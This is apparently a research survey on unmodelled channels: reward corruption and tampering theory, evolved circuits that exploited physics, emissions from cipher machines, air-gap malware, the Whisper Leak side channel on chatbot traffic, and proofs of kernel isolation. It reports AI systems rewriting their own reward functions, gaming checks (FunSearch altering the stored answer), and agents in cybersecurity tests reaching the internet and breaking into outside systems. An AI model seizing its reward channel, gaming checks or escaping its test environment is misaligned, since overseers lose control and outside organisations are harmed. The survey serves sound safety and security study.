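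| Room | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bedroom | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, only the shower's reward is corrupt. In world B, the shower's is correct and the kitchen's and bedroom's are corrupt. The robot would observe the same rewards in both worlds however long it explored, so it must behave the same way in both. If it stays in the shower, it loses 0.75 per step in world A compared with staying in the kitchen. If it stays in the kitchen, it loses 0.75 per step in world B. If it divides its time equally between the two rooms, it loses 0.375 per step in either world, half the maximum loss.

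The general proof uses the same kind of mirror image. For any world, replace each true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), and adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent that collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals an agent can collect in the original world, so that the largest total in the mirror world is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is also the worst possible regret in the original world, choosing the original world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

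It is unrealistic to assume that every kind of corruption is possible, but limiting corruption may not be enough to prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt, most states have fairly high rewards and the agent can move freely. In these cases, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones still cannot find out which are false. For almost any initial beliefs, its worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, or 0.75 with four such states.

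### Feedback from other states

In an ordinary decision process, the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues solve this with *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state receive information about the reward in another. For instance, a person might evaluate a recording of the shower and send the result while the robot is in the hall.

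Suppose that in every room the robot receives a report about a randomly chosen room, and that it knows at most one room corrupts the reports received there. In world A, the reports it receives in the kitchen, hall and bedroom all give the shower a reward of 0, while the report it receives in the shower gives a reward of 1. If the shower's true reward were 1, three rooms would have to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the true reward is 0.

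In general, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states. At most q of the reports are wrong, so the correct ones are in the majority. A single report is enough if it comes from a state the designers have made safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards this way in a finite expected time, after which its average regret approaches zero. Their general formula gives an upper bound of 4,096 steps for the four rooms, but a robot that moved at random would receive all 16 combinations of location and report after about 54 steps on average.

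This result requires errors to depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. A short circuit in the shower meets this condition, but a human evaluator who always misjudges the shower doesn't, because the reports would all agree and all be wrong. An outsider who interfered with the robot's receiver in three rooms would also defeat the majority vote.

The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that permanently rewired its receiver would violate this assumption, because it could never return to a state with working feedback. Decoupled feedback is therefore better suited to a faulty sensor than to an agent that has already taken control of the whole channel.

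### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with how its reward is provided. Suppose a screen shows a score for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the score and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent could conclude that its goal is to improve the world or to make the camera read a high number, since both explanations fit all its past rewards. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, faced the same ambiguity about its memory cell.

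The agent can test the two explanations by holding a paper with a high number in front of the camera. If its reward rises, that is evidence for the explanation about the camera. The agent then has a reason to control the camera permanently and to stop people from interfering. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

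- The agent can think of explanations for its rewards at least as well as a person can.
- It plans sensibly under uncertainty, including by running experiments when the information is worth the cost.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended.
- Testing the explanations is cheap.
- With enough possible actions, the agent probably has some way to take control of its reward.
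- An advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, when winning is possible.

The assumption about possible actions is the easiest for designers to make false. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption fails for an AI whose actions are restricted, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible.

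Designers could also try to give the agent a preference for the intended explanation, as BoMAI's penalty on memory was meant to do. A model trained on human writing might already have such a preference, because it has learned a great deal about what people mean by their instructions. But it has also learned how cameras and computers work, so it could easily form the unintended explanation.

A more basic objection is that a trained system may not try to maximise reward at all. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust a neural network's weights. The finished network has the habits and goals that this process strengthened, and these need not include seeking reward, much as evolution produced people who care about many things besides having descendants. Michael Cohen discusses this objection in an interview with Hear This Idea. The objection is serious because the argument is about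 agents that plan to achieve a goal they infer from their rewards. But the objection doesn't show that training never produces such agents, and anyone who deliberately builds one would still face the problem.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several designs that might avoid tampering, but have concerns about each. A short-sighted agent like BoMAI has no use for long-term control, and an agent that imitates people has no reward to seize. A *quantiliser* picks at random from a set of fairly good options instead of always taking the best. In the four-room example, a quantiliser that chose equally among the rooms with an observed reward of at least 0.5 would average about 0.42 per step in world A, while an agent that maximised observed reward would stay in the shower and get 0. These designs give up some performance for safety. For example, the quantiliser does worse than the maximiser in world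 B, where the shower really is the best room.

### Different kinds of evidence

The experiments with lasers, sound and radio show that real sensors violate the assumption of faithful observation. They don't show that an agent would choose to exploit this, because in each case people studied the sensor and designed the signal. The theories identify agents that would have a reason to tamper, but the delusion box gives the agent perfect control of its observations without any effort. A real agent would have to find a physical or digital way to get that control.

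*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time in new environments, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. The review considers the sequence of training tasks artificial, so the result shows that the behaviour can arise but is weak evidence of how often it would in normal use. The models tampered with software, which is a different skill from discovering that a microphone responds to light.

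Who does the tampering also affects which defences work. If an outsider shines a laser at a robot's microphone, the robot can check the microphone's signal against its camera's and report that nobody was speaking. An agent that benefits from a false reading has no reason to report it and may be able to alter both sensors. An outsider must also get a signal to the sensor and usually has to keep sending it, while the agent is always connected to its own sensors.

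The experiment in which a phone steered a toy car by playing music is the closest of these to an agent physically tampering with its own sensor. A program needed only permission to play sound to change the phone's motion readings. The researchers had worked out the right sound in advance, whereas no one had planned the physical input used by the evolved circuit that became a radio.

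## Search processes that found physical channels unprompted

An evolutionary algorithm generates a population of random designs, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the scoring and copying. The algorithm uses only the scores, so its user doesn't have to know how a good design would work. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex ran such searches on physical circuits instead of simulated ones, so anything that affected a circuit could affect its score, including things the researchers had not considered.

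### A tone detector without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. A conventional circuit would time the tone with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. The search could use 100 cells. Each reacts within a few nanoseconds, which is roughly 100,000 times shorter than the tones' periods.

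A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit, and the population contained 50 circuits. The computer loaded each one onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It then calculated

score = |k₁ × Σ (over 1 kHz bursts) iₜ − k₂ × Σ (over 10 kHz bursts) iₜ| / 10,

where iₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, small quirks in the measuring equipment gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them.

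The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output voltage looked right on an oscilloscope except for rare glitches, which were gone by about generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 cells contributed to performance, and some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

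Testing cells one at a time can miss small effects. Holding any one of certain corner cells fixed changed the score too little to measure, but holding all of them fixed had a noticeable effect. An engineer who rules out suspected channels one at a time could miss some for the same reason.

Later tests explained part of the mechanism. The circuit responds to how long each high pulse of the input lasts. Its feedback loops settle within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, and instruments detected no further activity in them until the pulse ended. Yet the correct output appears within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, so something must store the pulse's length. This may be a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges, but the tests could not confirm it. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The unconnected cells lay along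 signal paths whose exact delays mattered.

Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, centred on 31.2°C. At 43°C, with a light bulb beside the chip, and at 23.5°C, with the windows open on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones was wrong for a small fraction of the time. The circuit was therefore less fragile than some retellings suggest, such as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, which says it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

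Other researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a tone discriminator evolved on a newer chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit that produced pulses at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two it produced no output, and on the third it produced a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the circuit's frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. Dependence on a particular chip and temperature was therefore not unique to Thompson's equipment.

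### A logic gate that needed an oscilloscope

FPGAs are hard to analyse because nobody can attach a probe to the individual cells. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a more accessible alternative, a board of electronic switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. One of the first tasks was to evolve a NOT gate, which outputs a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high.

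The search had two transistors available, and after about 2,500 generations it produced a nearly perfect gate with no connection to the 0-volt line. Current needs a path back to 0 volts, and in this circuit it flowed through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. The oscilloscope has a resistance of 10 million ohms, which is high enough that people usually ignore its effect on a circuit. When Layzell unplugged it, the gate stopped working.

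Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that a simulation of a circuit like this worked once it included the oscilloscope as a resistor. The designers' model needed only one extra component, much as the graph of the printing program needed one extra arrow. The designers had known about the oscilloscope but had thought of it as a device for observing the circuit.

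### Ten transistors and a radio

In their main experiment, Bird and Layzell used the same kind of board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to build into chips, so they aimed to reach 25 kHz with ten transistors and no capacitors. The board had about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. The switches behave like small resistors with a little capacitance, so they could also become working parts of a circuit.

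The fitness function, which calculated the score, was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz,

score = a otherwise.

Here a is the strength of the output, and f is the average of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of these readings, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. The constant k converts frequency to volts so that the 25 kHz target corresponds to 3 volts.

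The researchers included the term a in this function, which rewards any output, even noise, because preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. The researchers also foresaw that circuits could pick up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, an unmodelled input, and they set the 60 Hz threshold so that this hum would not earn the frequency reward.

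Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how these worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits did not oscillate in simulation, even when the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the physical circuit. The switches were probably important, but the researchers could probe only their connections, not the circuitry inside them.

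Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score.

A made-up example shows how a weak signal could score so well. Suppose a circuit picks up a 0.03-volt signal that averages 24 kHz, and its lowest frequency reading is 90% of its highest. If a is also in volts, the score is 0.03 + (3/25,000) × 0.9 × 24,000, or about 2.62. A perfect 25 kHz oscillator with an output of 0.1 volts would score 3.1. A circuit with an output of 0.03 volts and no frequency above 60 Hz would score less than 0.04. The reward for noise could lead the search to amplifiers, and an amplifier that picked up the right radio signal then received most of the reward for oscillating.

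A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and they were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance by moving a hand close to the circuit. The output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth. The test shows that the circuits were extremely sensitive to their surroundings, but it doesn't identify the PCs as the source of the signal. The paper does not report what happened with the PCs switched off.

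An oscillator doesn't need an input signal, so the designers' model of these circuits included no observations. The radio waves were therefore an entirely unmodelled input.

Some of the successful oscillators were also sensitive to the mains supply. Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering, they stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, so they did not need the iron itself. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuits depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. The small disturbance from unplugging the iron presumably destroyed that condition.

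Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at Sussex, knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in a comparable way. In 1958, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where electric current makes iron threads grow. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day, the threads formed a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although Pask had not given it a microphone. He deliberately trained the device to respond to sound, whereas Bird and Layzell were not trying to make a radio.

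### Unexpected channels in software

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers must specify in advance every way a simulated device can interact with its surroundings. This is convincing for radio waves, which do not exist in a simulation unless someone puts them there. But software can also behave in ways its designers did not expect, and a search can find those behaviours.

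*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, to train teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought quite well. Because the rewards rose, the researchers had assumed that the agents were learning to fight. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

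David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the shooting game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model. The controller found movements that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting fireballs and could extinguish fireballs that were starting to form. It also had access to the model's internal state, which a person playing the real game would never see. Movements that exploit errors in the model usually fail in the real game.

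We can't tell from these accounts how common such behaviour is. Dharna and colleagues selected 26 anecdotes because the results were surprising, and nobody counted the projects in which nothing unusual happened. Retelling can also make a case more striking. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe the evolved radio but omit the ten runs that produced real oscillators. Bird and Layzell do not say how many circuits acted as radios.

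### The effect has to reach the score

In each of these cases, the unmodelled effect changed the score. The PCs' signals raised the frequency reading, and the oscilloscope was connected while the computer scored the NOT gates. The built-in AI's victories counted as the agents' own. The controller survived longer inside the model when the predicted monsters did not shoot.

The evolved circuits must also have emitted weak radio waves. As far as anyone knows, these did not affect the scores, so the search neither favoured nor discouraged them. Outward leaks can still happen by accident, as when the printing program's load reveals its key. But these experiments are evidence about effects that feed back into the score, as could happen through the return path that might give BoMAI a use for an unmodelled output. They provide little evidence about whether optimisation would strengthen a leak that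 does not affect the score.

The effect also has to be present fairly consistently during scoring. Thompson therefore proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. This should work for conditions the designers think to vary, but it would not have eliminated the radios if the same PCs had been running beside all ten chips.

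None of these searches involved planning or intent. The evolutionary algorithms had no concept of a radio or an oscilloscope, and the agents in the software cases learned whatever behaviour their training rewarded. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence that an AI system would deliberately look for a hidden channel, as the agents in theories of reward tampering do.

These results also don't set a limit on what such a system could find. A blind search needs a series of small improvements to follow. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1. A search like this would probably miss a channel that becomes useful only after several changes, none of which helps by itself. An agent that understood radio could plan all the changes at once.

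### Neural networks in digital arithmetic

Most neural networks run on hardware designed to suppress the physical variation that the evolved circuits used. In a digital chip, each gate pushes its output fully to 0 or 1, and a clock gives the gates time to settle before other parts of the chip use the result. A small change in temperature or voltage therefore doesn't affect the result unless it causes an error. The evolved tone detector had no clock and contained feedback loops that ordinary digital design forbids, so small physical differences could build up and affect the result.

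Ordinary training also depends only on the arithmetic. The training program calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. It then uses gradient descent, a method that works out with calculus how changing each weight would change the loss. How loudly the processor hums for a given set of weights doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't select for it. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes an exception. Its networks are unclocked gates on an FPGA, which gradient descent can't train. The researchers evolved them on the chip instead, so physical effects could again influence the score.

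Reinforcement learning is more complicated because the reward comes from outside the network. Let θ be the network's weights and π(a) the probability that it takes action a. Suppose the reward R depends on the action and also directly on the weights, through a side effect of computing such as heat. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ (over a) π(a) × R(a, θ),

and the product rule gives its gradient as

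∇J = Σ (over a) R(a, θ) × ∇π(a) + Σ (over a) π(a) × ∇R(a, θ).

The first sum covers changes that make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the second covers changes to the side effects of computing while the actions stay the same. Standard policy-gradient methods, which are widely used to train language models, estimate only the first sum because they assume that the weights affect the reward only through the actions. An evolutionary algorithm responds to both sums because it compares the scores of whole designs.

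An agent trained with a policy gradient is therefore unlikely to learn systematically to exploit the heat of its own arithmetic, even if that heat raised its reward. But like the StarCraft agents, it can learn to exploit any effect of its actions, including effects its designers didn't model. A language model's actions include every word it writes while working out an answer. Writing more words takes more time and power, so if either affects the reward, training can change how much the model writes.

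Physical variation can also affect the score when designers base it on a physical measurement. If a search rewards programs for running quickly on a particular server, the server's temperature and other users' jobs affect the results. A robot's reward may depend on a camera or microphone, and therefore on all the unmodelled inputs to that sensor.

Software running on a correctly working digital computer, though, can probably find unmodelled channels most easily in other software. Dharna and colleagues give an example from FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. The researchers checked a program's output by comparing it with a correct answer stored in the computer's memory. FunSearch produced code that found this answer and changed it to make it easier to match.

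## Reports from systems in use

Cipher machines provide the best-documented case of an unmodelled output causing trouble in practice. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing the 131-B2 mixer, a device that the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teletype messages. They used it with one-time tapes, a cipher that nobody can break mathematically if the tape is random and never reused. An oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the mixer advanced, and by studying the spikes the researcher could read the message without breaking the cipher.

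This account comes from *TEMPEST*, an article named after the US National Security Agency (NSA) cover name for compromising radiation. According to Crypto Museum, it appeared in a secret NSA journal in 1972, and the agency released part of it in 2007.

### Cipher centres and hidden antennas

Bell reported the problem to the Army's Signal Corps, whose officers doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field. Bell's engineers therefore set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text that the centre was processing.

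Bell then built a mixer with shielding and electrical filters. The shielding had to enclose the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. The Signal Corps rejected the mixer and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. That zone extended only about 50 feet from its middle, although Bell had just read messages from 80 feet away.

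After the war the people involved left, the files were lost or destroyed, and the problem was apparently forgotten. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it in the same mixer and read messages about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. A new policy required signals-intelligence sites to control the area within 200 feet, run at least ten teletype machines at once to confuse an eavesdropper, or get a waiver. According to the NSA article, the 200-foot distance was arbitrary. It was the largest zone most sites could maintain, and nobody had evidence that interception was impractical beyond it.

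All the other cipher machines the engineers tested also radiated. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line changed with the number of rotors moving, much as the printing program's load changed with its key. Some repairs changed the form of the leak without stopping it. Teletype machines used five relays for each character, which produced five small spikes. When engineers made all the relays operate together, the five spikes became one, but its size depended on the character, so analysts could still read the text quickly.

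Sound was harder to exploit. An eavesdropper usually needed a microphone in the same room, because even a sheet of paper in front of a keyboard could spoil the recording. Ordinary acoustic tiles helped the eavesdropper by reducing echoes.

In all these cases, Americans were attacking their own machines. The evidence that other countries attacked American machines too is mostly circumstantial. In 1962, an officer inspecting the area around a US cipher centre in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, perhaps 100 feet away. It was gone by the next day. In 1964, searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, along with a large metal grid in the ceiling above the communications area. Soviet interference standards from 1954 were also stricter for teletype machines than for industrial motors, although the motors were noisier. This evidence suggests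 somebody was trying to collect emissions, but it doesn't show that anyone recovered a message.

Peter Wright, a former scientist at the British security service MI5, described a clearer success in his memoir. In 1960, British intelligence failed to break the French diplomatic cipher, but Wright and a colleague noticed a faint second signal in the encrypted traffic. They built equipment to recover it and found that it was the unencrypted text, which had leaked through the cipher machine. Wright's account is one participant's recollection, but it describes the same kind of leak that Bell and the CIA had measured.

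There are even fewer public reports of covert channels between programs, such as the kernel's disk quota. Millen explains that people doubted anyone used them because an attacker would have to plant a program that finds the secret data and leaks it slowly to a second program, without either setting off an alarm. The question of whether this had ever happened was so sensitive that it went unanswered for many years. At a workshop in the 1990s, somebody asked Bob Morris, who had been chief scientist of the NSA's computer security centre, and he said yes.

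Morris was in a position to know, so his answer has some value as evidence. But Millen records no case, date or victim, and the answer doesn't indicate how often such attacks happened or whether they worked. The answer also concerned programs sharing a computer, so it isn't evidence that anyone had signalled through heat or sound.

### Malware on isolated networks

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission. The review would have included frameworks that used sound or radio, because its definition covered any offline covert link between the isolated system and the attacker.

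The finding is firmer for some frameworks than for others. For three of them, ESET had only leaked documents and no samples to analyse. Another, Ramsay, became known in 2020. According to a report quoted on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, ESET could not determine how Ramsay's operators got data out of isolated machines. ESET may have learned more before its 2021 review.

In 2013, the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described a malware infection, nicknamed badBIOS, that seemed to pass data between laptops by ultrasound, but nobody confirmed it. ESET says there have been alleged sightings of physical channels in real attacks, but no publicly analysed, peer-reviewed case.

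Later cases mostly follow the same pattern:

- ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least 2019, and on a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. The tools used removable media, according to Kratos' *Adversaries develop new tactics for breaching air gapped networks*.
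- Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, reports that a group backed by North Korea used removable media to pass commands and information between isolated systems.
- Infected USB drives reached computers of Japan's army in 2024. 24 Канал's *Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia, says that investigators found the malware on more than 50 of nearly 480 computers. Almost half of the infected machines were connected to isolated systems holding secret data.

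The Japanese army said that no secrets had leaked, because the malware could not reach its operators over the internet. But a drive that carries malware in can also carry data out, as drives did in the frameworks that ESET reviewed.

Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* describes an intrusion that the security company Sygnia traced to 2016. The network had no direct internet connection, but attackers reached it through a chain of servers, without a USB drive, and remained undetected for almost ten years. People called the network air-gapped, but it didn't meet the strict definition because it could be reached through other machines.

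New physical channels, such as the USB power signals of 2026, still come from laboratories. Mordechai Guri's group demonstrated many of the earlier ones, but the malware sample from the field that he examined in *USBCulprit* (Guri, 2021) used USB sticks to spread and to carry data out. The paper describes malware that can cross an air gap as a rare find.

### Whisper Leak

The size and timing of an AI service's network traffic are an unmodelled output that an eavesdropper can collect without planting anything. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Encryption hides the text, but with the usual ciphers each encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a constant. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore record how long each piece is and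 when it arrives.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these records reveal what a conversation is about. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from various providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from sizes, timings or both, and tested them on 20 versions of the question kept out of training.

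The classifiers were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's. Sizes usually revealed more than timings. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score that rounded to 100%, while timings alone gave at most 64.3%.

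Conversations on the target topic would be much rarer for a real eavesdropper, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, and for eight of those models, 50%.

The projection is much less certain than it sounds. The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. With a set that size, one false alarm would reduce the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to 10.5% for an eavesdropper who catches half the targets. Four of the models are listed at 10.5%. Even with no false alarms in 2,343 questions, the true rate could be about 13 in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the targets would flag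 about 64 unrelated conversations for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative interpretation.

The experiment also covered only one narrow topic and the first answer in each conversation. Longer conversations might reveal more, and in a larger test on GPT-4o, with 121,111 recorded conversations, the classifiers kept improving with more training data. But real traffic is more varied than the test traffic, so the classifiers might perform worse on it.

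McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. Cloudflare had introduced similar padding in 2024, after other researchers used token lengths to reconstruct chatbots' answers.

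In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, padding reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. But in the main experiment, the score for the same model was only 93.4% without padding. The two rounds of data collection therefore differed by 4.1 points without padding, almost as much as the 4.6-point drop with padding. Padding also does not hide the timing.

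Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study of a similar leak in speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and keeping the correct guesses. Even with a setting that makes answers vary, the study's attack was between 24% and 99.6% accurate, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% for random guessing. This attack was a separate one, and the study did not retest the providers' fixes.

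Whisper Leak shows that commercial services leaked information about their users' conversations. Neither McDonald and Bar Or nor Microsoft reports that anyone has used the attack against real users, but an eavesdropper who only records traffic would leave no trace on the provider's systems.

### AI agents outside their test environments

OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models in a cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left test environments connected to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported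 that researchers in a separate UK government test had deliberately enabled network access.

The gaps were therefore in software and permissions, and neither company's statement mentions a physical emission. This is to be expected, because the agents were trying to retrieve information and needed a two-way connection, which the hum of a power supply would not have provided.

### Cost and concealment

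The difficulty of using physical channels probably explains much of this record. Signalling by sound or radio requires both malware on the isolated computer and a nearby receiver. If a USB drive brought the malware in, a drive can usually carry the data out, and it holds far more than the laboratory channels could send in a reasonable time.

*PIXHELL Attack* (2024), which describes the screens that emit sound, accepts that the known malware used USB drives but argues that attackers might turn to physical channels where USB drives are banned. This is plausible, but the ban would also make it harder to install the malware. A physical channel would be most useful to someone who had one chance to install it, such as an insider or a supplier who tampers with the hardware before delivery.

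The cost argument is weaker for passive eavesdropping, which needs no malware. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that the signal-processing equipment was once available only to well-funded spies but has come within reach of amateurs. An eavesdropper still has to get close to a target worth the effort. On the internet, an eavesdropper whose own equipment carries the traffic may not need to.

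Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. ESET points out that security companies discover malware through reports from the computers they protect, and isolated computers don't send any. A framework that uses USB drives often has a second component on a connected computer, where security software may find it, but an attack that transmits to a radio receiver across the street has no such component.

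If the 17 frameworks were a random sample of all those in use, finding no physical channels among them would be compatible with a true share of up to roughly 16%. If physical channels were only a tenth as likely to be discovered as other channels, that limit would rise to about two-thirds. The factor of ten is invented, and the cost argument makes a share near two-thirds unlikely, but the count of 17 to none can't establish that by itself.

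Even intrusions that leave evidence can take a long time to find. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but the company discovered them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Those runs left transcripts to review, whereas the officer in Japan found the hidden antenna only by walking past it.

Governments know of cases missing from the public record, so their spending on protection is a further clue. US intelligence agencies still require TEMPEST protection for their most secret rooms, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*. The agencies may know of recent attacks, or may just be keeping a 1950s precaution because a mistake would do so much damage.

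## Tests of shielding, isolation and limits on leak rate

Governments' spending on protection suggests that they take these channels seriously, but it doesn't show how well the protection works. The most detailed evidence of how effective protection is comes from software, where researchers can prove that some channels are closed and measure what gets through the others.

### A kernel proof without a clock

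seL4 is a microkernel, a small core that manages memory, messages and running programs and leaves the rest of an operating system's work to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Toby Murray and colleagues (2013) proved that it can divide a computer into partitions that exchange information only where its configuration allows. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof. It assumes a strong attacker: every program is malicious, the programs work together, and the attacker knows all the code in the system.

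The proof establishes a version of noninterference, which requires that if two runs differ only in one partition's secret, a partition with no right to the secret observes the same memory, registers and kernel replies in both. The team proved this for a specification of the kernel, and an earlier proof had shown that the C code does only what the specification permits. A vague specification can still hide a leak in the code. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that is specified to return any integer. Code that returned a secret number would satisfy this specification. Murray's team therefore removed all the vagueness that a program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

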